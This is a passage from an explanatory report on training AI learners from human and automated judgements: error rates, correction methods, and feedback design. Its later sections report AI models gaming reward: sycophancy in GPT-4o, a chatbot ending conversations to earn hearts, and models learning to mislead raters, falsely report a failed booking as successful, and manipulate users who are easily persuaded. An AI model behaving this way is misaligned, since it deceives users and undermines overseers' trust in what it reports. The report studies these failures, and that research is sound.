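In a small simulation, the learner needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 without active selection. The proof assumes that a rater is always more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one, and that errors are independent. The first assumption fails if a rater judges the robot on the grid by its straight-line distance from the charger, because that rater will reject the useful step up no matter how often the robot asks.

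### One verdict, or a check every few steps

In a long task, even a verdict on every attempt may give little information about the early steps. A learner may recover from an early mistake or fail later after a good start, so each further step makes it harder to tell from the verdict whether the attempt began well. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) calculates how quickly this information is lost.

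Let η be the largest share of the statistical difference between them that can survive one step. For example, suppose an attempt is always either on track or off track, with a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81. If D measures the difference immediately after a good or bad step, and the verdict comes d steps later, the number of verdicts needed to tell whether the step was good is at least about

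1 / (ηᵈ × D)

The table shows the results for η = 0.9 and D = 0.1.

| Steps until the next judgement | Judged attempts needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29 |
| 25 | 139 |
| 50 | 1,940 |
| 100 | 376,000 |

With these values, a million verdicts can give some information about steps up to about 110 before the end. Doubling the number of verdicts extends this range by fewer than seven steps.

If someone also checks every k steps whether the attempt is still on track, information has to last at most k steps. In a 100-step task, three evenly spaced checks reduce the minimum number of attempts for the hardest step from 376,000 to 139. Even spacing is best if information fades at a constant rate. Otherwise, the checks should be closer together where it fades fastest.

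Extra attempts from the same starting point, as in GRPO, add little information if they tend to repeat the same mistakes. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2, 500 attempts give the learner only about as much information as five independent ones.

These limits apply to a test that uses only the verdicts. A learner that also sees the states in between can do better, for instance by first discovering that the square above the charger is valuable and then working backwards. Emadi mentions a 2025 result by Jia and colleagues that the amounts of data needed with verdicts and with step labels differ by at most a polynomial factor when the recorded attempts cover the situations a good policy would meet. Emadi argues that this does not help with long chains of reasoning, because the coverage requirement grows exponentially with their length. In practice, η is hard to know for a language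 model or a robot, so the formula is more useful for deciding where to put checks than for calculating how many labels to collect.

### Asking people, or waiting for them

A program can ask for judgements at set times or let people volunteer them. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in virtual reality. Forty-four participants sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot made deliveries. Participants pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down to say whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 could open the question whenever they liked.

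| | Requested | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of yeses | 93% | 78% |
| Noes per person, approximately | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The volunteers gave fewer judgements but about twice as many noes. Their judgements also agreed much more closely with what they said in a questionnaire after the session about how safe they had felt. The extra requests did not measurably increase mental effort.

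The design may have exaggerated the difference. The requests came just as the robot completed a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so it always kept a "sufficient" distance in the sense of avoiding a collision. The researchers excluded four people who gave no judgements, although getting no answer is the main risk of relying on volunteers. They did not train a robot on the judgements, so we don't know whether five volunteered judgements would teach it more than nine requested ones.

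#### Keeping people interested

Raters may also give more judgements if they can see what their work achieves. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 51 people trained TAMER to play Tetris for up to a week. One group used the ordinary interface, another saw a chart of the lines the learner had cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of the learner's uncertainty, which was higher when the board looked unlike those the person had already judged.

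| Interface | Judgements compared with the ordinary interface | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 927 |
| Performance chart | +165% | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty chart | +390% | 645 |

The people who gave the most judgements trained the worst learners, although the differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues suspect that these people tried to lower the uncertainty bars instead of teaching good play. These people gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle, which probably taught the learner little.

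Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which TAMER was programmed to choose worse actions when feedback became sparse. This also produced more feedback and worse learners. Both results suggest that designers should measure how well the learner performs, not just how many judgements it receives.

### Using judgements only to guide exploration

In FRESH, a wrong judgement can change what the learner tries to achieve. *HuGE* (Human Guided Exploration), which Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, introduced, avoids this by using human answers only to decide where a robot should explore. People see two states that the robot has reached and say which is closer to the goal. The method then repeats four steps:

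1. A model learns from these comparisons to estimate how far each state is from the goal.
2. The robot picks a state it has reached before, usually one with a low estimated distance, and tries to return to it.
3. From there, it explores at random.
4. It treats each state it reached as if that had been the goal all along, and learns to imitate the actions that led there. This is called *hindsight relabelling*.

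The comparisons affect only the choice of state in step 2. If people judge the robot on the grid by its straight-line distance to the charger, they will rank its starting square, which is 2 squares away, ahead of the square at the top of the second column, which is 2.83 away. The robot will then explore from the start too often. It will still get over the wall eventually, and when it reaches the charger, it will learn the route from its own record. If closeness were its reward, climbing would lower that reward, and the robot might never leave the start.

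Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries for a simulated kitchen task. They suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes on average. The simulated robot learned faster from these comparisons than from a program's, perhaps because the program used a cruder measure of progress. A real robot learned to pick up and place objects in 20 hours with about 130 comparisons, and to draw in six hours with 150. In both cases it started from five demonstrations.

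When the researchers added errors to simulated answers, learning took longer but still succeeded. Asking questions more often reduced the robot's practice time but increased the total number of answers it needed. Frequent questions therefore make more sense for a real robot, whose practice time is scarce, than for a simulation.

HuGE requires a goal that someone can specify as a state, such as an object's final position. It would not help with a goal like walking naturally, which depends on the whole movement. In a large environment, bad answers can still lead a robot to spend a very long time exploring the wrong area.

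#### Robots that nobody resets

HuGE needs someone to return the robot to its starting position after each attempt. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with a method called GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning). The robot alternates between trying to reach the goal and trying to get back to the start, so it practises both without anyone having to move it back.

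A state close to the goal may be a poor choice for exploration, because the robot might not know how to get there from its current position. GEAR therefore uses a second model to estimate, from past attempts, which states the robot can reach. It then uses the human comparisons to choose among those states. If none is suitable, the robot explores at random. The comparisons can come from online workers at any time, and the robot continues practising while it waits. Balsells and colleagues used the system to train robots in simulation and in the real world.

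### Brain signals as judgements

Some researchers try to obtain judgements without asking for them. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, called an *error-related potential*, that scalp electrodes can detect. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a network to estimate from these recordings the probability p that a person had seen an error. A simulated robot arm then received 1 − p as an additional reward while it learned to move a can past obstacles.

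| Reward | Success in the last third of training |
|---|---|
| Only for finishing, with penalties for collisions | 0% |
| The same, plus brain signals | 39% |
| The same, plus a hand-written reward for following a good path | 54% |

The network classified most people's signals correctly 70 to 90 per cent of the time, so fairly unreliable judgements were still useful when the learner received many of them. But the researchers trained the simulated arm by replaying signals from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether live signals would work as well, particularly over hours of training, when a person's attention might wander. A formula like 1 − p also treats the absence of an error signal as approval, so a learner could get high rewards because the person had stopped paying attention.

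## Random errors in judgements

The experiment with brain signals suggests that a learner can still improve when some judgements are wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many judgements, so they mostly slow learning. How much they slow it depends on two error rates.

### Two error rates and one number

Let a be the false yes rate, the share of wrong behaviour that gets a yes, and b the false no rate, the share of right behaviour that gets a no. Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Wrong behaviour then earns a on average, and right behaviour earns 1 − b. If r is the true judgement, also 1 or 0, both cases fit one formula:

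expected judgement = a + (1 − a − b) × r

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, right behaviour averages 0.9 and wrong behaviour 0.2. The leading a is the same whatever the learner did, so it disappears when the learner subtracts a baseline. The gap between right and wrong remains:

J = 1 − a − b = 0.7

On average, a policy-gradient update still points in the correct direction but is only 70 per cent as large as it would be with perfect judgements. When both error rates are equal, J is 2C − 1, where C is the accuracy that Advise uses. A rater who gets 14 per cent of answers wrong, the rate implied by Yu and colleagues' repeated clips, has a J of 0.72.

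Suppose a learner compares two ways of starting a task by how often each gets a yes. The errors shrink the difference between the two rates to 0.7 of its true size. The number of judgements needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the learner needs about twice as many judgements (1/0.7²) as it would without the errors.

That figure holds if the task succeeds about half the time. If success is rare, false yeses can outnumber true ones and drown them out. For a true success rate p, the share of yeses is q = a + Jp, and the number of judgements grows by a factor of

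q(1 − q) / (J² × p(1 − p))

The table applies this to three raters who all have a J of 0.7.

| True success rate | a = 0.2, b = 0.1 | Only false yeses (a = 0.3) | Only false noes (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 4.5 times | 5.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 34 times | 44 times | 1.4 times |

A beginner that succeeds once in a hundred attempts therefore suffers far more from a generous rater than from a strict one.

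If J is 0, a yes is equally likely after right and wrong behaviour, and no number of judgements will help. A rater who tosses a coin has a J of 0, and so does one who approves everything, since a is then 1 and b is 0. If J is negative, a yes is more likely after wrong behaviour than after right behaviour, for instance because the rater has mixed up the buttons. The learner then gets steadily worse, and more judgements speed up the decline.

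### Testing the formula with programmed mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived these three outcomes for GRPO and tested them on a 3-billion-parameter language model learning to write Python programs. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers changed some of the verdicts at random. After two passes through about 10,000 problems, they measured how often the model solved new problems at the first try. Before training, it had solved about 12.8 per cent.

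| a | b | J | Problems solved | Share of the error-free gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% | – |

With a fixed amount of training, the gain roughly followed J. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for a J only just below zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and marked as wrong, adding more false "no" judgements.

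In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false yeses harm learning more than false noes. Rad and colleagues' formula for the speed of learning at any moment fits this result better than their formula for late training, which they link it to. The late-training formula predicts the opposite, with faster convergence when there are no false noes. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, so the speed at any moment is proportional to J divided by that deviation. At the starting success rate, the deviation is about 0.19 with only false noes and 0.44 with only false yeses, so this formula predicts that learning starts more than twice as fast with only false noes. The real advantage would be smaller, because most groups of eight attempts in that case would contain no yes.

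#### Forty per cent wrong, and hardly worse

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems. They picked questions at random and reversed the verdict on every answer to those questions. With 40 per cent of questions reversed, the model's score on a standard test rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with error-free verdicts. Training failed when 50 per cent were reversed, where J is 0.

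The small loss when 40 per cent of verdicts are wrong, and J is only 0.2, is weak evidence of tolerance to errors, because this model needed little guidance. It still reached a peak of 70.2 per cent when the researchers rewarded it only for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers. Much of the improvement must have come from bringing out abilities that the model already had.

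In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a related Qwen model whose score on the same test rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the training algorithm, the model's strength or test questions that it had already seen. High scores from Qwen models on this test are therefore weak evidence that errors do little harm.

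A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did much worse in Lv and colleagues' experiment. Its score fell to zero when the verdicts on 30 per cent of questions were reversed, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. The model had also learned poorly from error-free verdicts, and Lv and colleagues conclude that a model's tolerance for errors depends on how well it can already reason.

How the errors are spread also matters. In a 2026 study by Plesner and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the verdicts in up to 15 per cent of groups lowered it by less than 2. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, expected errors on individual answers to have little effect on the final result, so they reversed the verdicts on whole questions.

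#### Does the lost accuracy come back?

In Rad and colleagues' theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, and errors only delay it. They stopped training too early to confirm this. The theory also assumes that nothing restrains the model, but developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training then settles where the effect of the penalty balances the effect of the judgements. Errors weaken only the effect of the judgements, so the model ends up closer to where it started, however long training continues.

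El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, trained several models with such a penalty and found that their scores fell by widely varying amounts. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, one model's score on competition mathematics fell from 52.8 to 52.6 per cent, and another's fell from 52.2 to 24.9 per cent. J was 0.3 in both cases, so J alone cannot predict how far a score will fall.

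*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computation closes the accuracy gap caused by wrong verdicts. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics using verdicts with added errors, and varied the number of attempts per problem. The gap persisted even with many more attempts.

#### From checkers to people

In all these experiments, an automatic checker produced the verdicts and the researchers added the errors, so applying the results to human raters is an inference. This inference is most plausible for slips, such as pressing the wrong button, which resemble random reversals. Error rates also differ between raters, drift during a session and probably rise on hard cases, so a single pair of values for a and b describes them only roughly.

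Lv and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes a little closer to human judgement. They trained reward models on people's ratings of how helpful chatbot replies were, stopping early to get less accurate versions, and used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o then compared the copies' replies. The copy trained with an 85-per-cent-accurate reward model won only 4 percentage points more often than it lost against the copy trained with a 75-per-cent-accurate one. The margin was about 25 points against the copy trained with a 65-per-cent-accurate one. The less accurate reward models also gave scores closer to the middle of the scale, so accuracy was not the only difference.

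### Inverting the error rates

If a and b are known, a program can undo their average effect by solving the first formula for r. This is the *backward correction*, which researchers adapted from methods for training classifiers on mislabelled data. It has two steps:

1. Measure a and b on a sample of behaviour whose true judgements are known.
2. Replace every judgement during training with (judgement − a) / J.

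With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a yes becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a no becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. Right behaviour then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and wrong behaviour averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same averages that perfect judgements would give.

The correction adds no information about which judgements were wrong. Once the learner subtracts a baseline, the correction only scales up the signal and the noise together, by a factor of 1/J. This helps if another training term has a fixed size, such as the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It also helps if judgements come from several sources with different error rates, because it puts them on a common scale.

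The correction has no effect in standard GRPO because, as El Mansouri and colleagues point out, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling. They instead divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free verdicts would have had. For example, if a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the corrected verdicts have a variance of 0.478, of which errors contribute 0.291. Subtracting that contribution leaves 0.1875, the variance of error-free verdicts (0.25 × 0.75).

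#### How much it helped

The table shows results on school mathematics for a small Qwen model trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With error-free verdicts, the model scored 74.3 per cent.

| a | b | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
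| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

A small Llama model did better with corrected errors (71.0 per cent) than with no errors (65.7 per cent). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also prevents overfitting. Alternatively, the larger updates may have helped by themselves, in which case weakening the penalty might have worked as well.

They also tried the correction on real reward models, whose error rates they had to measure. With one that had a = 0.02 and b = 0.39, the correction raised the Llama model's score from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent. On programming tasks, with a reward model that approved 53 per cent of wrong programs, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.5 points.

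Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also tested the correction in standard GRPO without adjusting the standard deviation, which should be equivalent to no correction. With one reward model, it scored 3.7 points lower than uncorrected training. They took this as a sign that the adjustment is necessary, but equivalent methods should differ only by random variation between runs.

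Sumyk and Kosovan got their extra gain by using this method to correct the verdicts on their computer-use agents. They set aside a third of their tasks to measure the judging model's errors separately for each operating system.

#### When it fails

The correction becomes unreliable as J approaches zero, because it divides by a small, uncertain number. According to a bound that El Mansouri and colleagues prove, about 450 right and 450 wrong examples are enough to estimate a J of 0.7 to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For a J of 0.2, the bound rises to about 5,500 of each.

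The examples also have to resemble what the learner does. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong examples by altering correct answers, for instance by changing numbers. A learner's mistakes may be more convincing, in which case the actual false yes rate would be higher than the measured one.

### Forward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed the backward correction for such checkers and an alternative, the *forward correction*, which needs only the false no rate. The forward correction reweights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average, without reconstructing the true judgement.

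Suitable weights are b for a yes and −(1 − b) for a no, where b is the probability that right behaviour gets a no. With b = 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. Right behaviour then gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 on average, so training doesn't directly change its probability. If wrong behaviour gets a yes with probability a = 0.2, its average is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong behaviour less likely, and right behaviour gains the probability that wrong behaviour loses.

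The average weight for wrong behaviour is always −J, so the direction is correct for any a, provided J is positive. The weights are not divided by J, so they stay small even when errors are common. But the signal is still weaker by the factor J, so the learner still needs more judgements. In plain REINFORCE, using these weights is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 1 − b.

Measuring b alone also takes less work, because a false no occurs only among the rejections. A small language model rechecks about 10 per cent of the checker's rejections during training and estimates how many were mistaken. A typical mistake is to reject 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3.

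Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training, and that the forward correction learned faster and stayed stable when there were more errors. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it when the added false "no" judgements depended on the answer's format. With the real errors of a rule-based checker, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

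The forward correction failed in a 2026 study by Zhu and Kang, even when they gave it the true error rates. They replaced correct reference answers with the mistakes the model was most likely to make, so the checker approved those mistakes. According to a summary of the study by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), the loss in test accuracy was more than 9 per cent. Bridgewater also explains that earlier work had found training on "100 per cent wrong" answers almost harmless because many of those answers were right.

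### Finding the wrong judgements

Neither correction identifies individual mistakes. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, try to do so by comparing each judgement with those on similar actions. Their method adds a filter to Deep COACH:

1. A classifier learns from a small set of error-free judgements to predict whether an action in a given state will get a yes or a no.
2. The learner collects new judgements, some of them wrong, and stores them.
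3. For each update, the program draws a batch of stored judgements and ranks them by how badly the classifier predicted them.
4. It keeps the best-predicted ones. If 30 per cent of judgements are wrong, it keeps 70 per cent of the batch.
5. It reverses some of the worst-predicted ones, since the opposite of a wrong yes is a correct no, and discards any that remain.
6. Both the policy and the classifier train on the kept and reversed judgements.

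Suppose the rater has approved going up beside the wall many times and then rejects it once by accident. The classifier predicts a yes, so its prediction for this judgement is among its worst, and the program changes the no to a yes. This can remove noise, whereas the two corrections only rescale it.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, unlocking a door and landing a spacecraft. A program judged the actions and gave the wrong answer 30 or 40 per cent of the time. With 30 per cent errors and a limited number of judgements, the method did well on all three tasks and clearly outperformed Deep COACH. In one pole-balancing test without the reversing step, the share of correct judgements in the filtered batches rose from 70 to about 95 per cent. With 40 per cent errors, the method still performed best, but it was unstable at pole balancing and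 did not reach the score that counts as a successful landing in the spacecraft task.

The tests also support the formula. Without any filter, Deep COACH eventually learned to balance the pole even when 40 per cent of the judgements were wrong, as long as it could have as many judgements as it needed. When the number was limited, it got worse as training went on.

#### What the filter assumes

The program needs the overall error rate, which determines how many judgements it keeps. It also needs a starting set of reliable judgements. In the pole task, 25 to 40 were enough, depending on the error rate. The method still worked when 10 or 20 per cent of the judgements in the starting set were wrong, but it began to break down at 30 per cent. The classifier has to keep learning because the learner soon reaches states unlike those in the starting set.

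Li and colleagues also assume that every action in a given state has one correct judgement. This conflicts with COACH, which treats a yes as meaning "better than usual". If a rater raised the standard as the learner improved, the classifier would at first assign the new noes a low probability, and the program might change them to yeses. The researchers have not tested the method with people.

### Errors that follow a pattern

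All of these methods make an assumption about how errors are distributed. Gupta and Joshi, following a study by Egashira and colleagues, call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the behaviour was right or wrong. An error is *systematic* if its probability depends on some other feature of the behaviour, such as the format of an answer or a camera angle that makes a grasp look successful.

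Two raters with the same error rates can teach a learner very different things. Suppose both approve 20 per cent of wrong moves and reject 10 per cent of right ones, so J is 0.7 for each. The first rater makes these mistakes at random, so any wrong move gets a yes 20 per cent of the time and any right move 90 per cent, and with enough judgements the learner can tell which is better. The second rater's false yeses all fall on one kind of wrong move, such as stepping towards the charger when the wall blocks the way. This rater approves those moves every time, and so more often than the right moves.

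When a learner chooses between those two kinds of move, the signal is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, as if J were negative, even though J is 0.7 overall. More judgements reinforce the wrong choice. Correcting for the average error rates doesn't change how the two kinds of move rank, and a classifier trained on enough of these judgements will learn to predict the false yes. Extra raters help only if they don't make the same mistake.

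Error rates may also change during training. If judges systematically mistake a certain behaviour for progress, the learner can learn to produce it, so an error that was rare when measured can become common. The learner can't exploit random false yeses this way, because nothing it does makes them more likely.

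## Errors the learner can exploit

A systematic error by the judges, such as approving wrong answers whenever the explanation is persuasive, can become more frequent during training because the learner produces more of whatever gets a yes.

### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answers. Right answers make up 30 per cent, and raters approve 90 per cent of them. Obvious mistakes make up 69 per cent, and raters approve 5 per cent of them. Convincing mistakes make up 1 per cent, and raters approve 95 per cent of them. In each round, the model learns to imitate only the approved answers, so the share of each kind grows or shrinks in proportion to its approval rate.

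| Rounds of training | Right answers | Convincing mistakes | All answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 86% | 3% | 81% | 24% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 67% | 33% | 92% | 95% |
| 100 | 12% | 88% | 94% | 95% |

Accuracy peaks at 96 per cent in the third round and then falls, while approval keeps rising, so a developer who tracked only approval would miss the decline.

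More judgements of the same kind would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact approval rates. If the raters are right but a reward model has predicted their judgements incorrectly, new judgements of the learner's current behaviour can reveal the error. If the raters themselves are wrong, they will make the same mistake in the new judgements.

Convincing mistakes can spread even when raters approve them less often than right answers, because a convincing mistake may be the model's only way to get a yes on a problem that is too hard for it.

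### Training on "Love" reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot using Love reactions, the hearts users can add to a reply by holding it down. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. That link was slightly stronger than the one for thumbs-up, but it doesn't show that the replies did people good, since people may also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

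About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, selected so that 10 per cent had a heart. Replies without a heart counted as a no, although most users had simply not reacted. The reward model predicts the chance of a heart using up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.

To test it, the researchers compared its average prediction on 10,000 fixed prompts with live reactions to ten versions of the chatbot, and found a correlation of 0.95. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, so the test shows how well the predictions worked before training could exploit their errors.

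The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Live Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

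The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a margin of error from less than 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent.

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot therefore learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear.

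The reward model also gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter it, but safety scores still fell in both versions.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable, or *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

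OpenAI initially thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the company thought they had probably amplified the problem. Neither this account nor the company's first statement compares training with and without the ratings, so we don't know how much they contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

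OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. The company completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied on thumbs ratings and preferences, the same kind of approval used in training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

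### Wrong answers that are harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with human raters, measured how training changes the false yes rate. It used two small models of the time. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. For this model, 35 raters had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

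The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because the students typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | False yes rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of how people judge arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
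| Questions, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct answers barely changed. Raters put in at least as much effort after training, and the students spent slightly longer on each program. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled raters far less often.

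In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code Wen and colleagues used. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models did not see the passages. The learner could therefore earn more reward by becoming persuasive, but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, though their paper doesn't mention these cuts.

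When Chandna and colleagues used full passages, a newer model and written-out reasoning, accuracy in one of the three settings rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the exploitation disappeared. It did not return when they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, so the original result may depend partly on the older model. They did not repeat the human study, so the false yes rates still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people, but not how often this happens when the learner has a fair chance of answering correctly. Chandna and colleagues accept that the general risk exists and note that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

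### A few users are enough

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model with KTO in repeated rounds, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour that earned approval. In one setting, users couldn't see that a booking had failed, and the model learned to tell them it had succeeded.

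In another setting, only 2 per cent of users approved of harmful encouragement, and their descriptions included hints that they were easily persuaded. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. An average error rate can hide this. If 2 per cent of users always approve a harmful reply and nobody else does, the false yes rate is 2 per cent overall but 100 per cent among those users.

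Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but the learner sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

The users were all language models that the researchers had instructed to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows how a learner can exploit such users, but not how many real users would behave this way.

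### Approval now, benefit later

In two experiments from late 2026, people rated assistants that differed in usefulness or accuracy. Neither experiment trained a model on the ratings, but both indicate which behaviour such training would favour.

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people each write two workplace documents with an AI assistant. For the first document, about half used a version from Microsoft Research that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before it wrote a draft. For the second, everyone used the ordinary assistant.

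| | With planning aids | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first document | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Remembered first topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Remembered second topic three days later | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The planning aids improved first documents by 0.29 standard deviations. The same people also wrote second documents that were 0.21 standard deviations better, and gave the assistant clearer instructions. But they rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. A learner trained on those ratings would tend to drop the planning questions.

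A language model scored the documents, and human raters scored a fifth of them. The two agreed only moderately, but the human raters also preferred the documents written with the aids. Only 159 people returned for the memory test. The low ratings of the assistant may not have been mistaken, since people may reasonably object to spending 11 extra minutes on a modest improvement. But when they gave those ratings, they could not yet know that their next document would also be better or that they would remember more.

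Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one model under four sets of instructions while a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version.

When 200 people discussed policy questions with the assistant, they rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, by about 0.5 to 0.8 points out of 5. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. In a separate writing task with 198 people, people wrote equally good emails with all four versions. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

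### Judging after the outcome

If immediate approval is misleading, raters can wait until they know what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the outcome so that nobody has to wait. In their main example, a chatbot advises a shopper:

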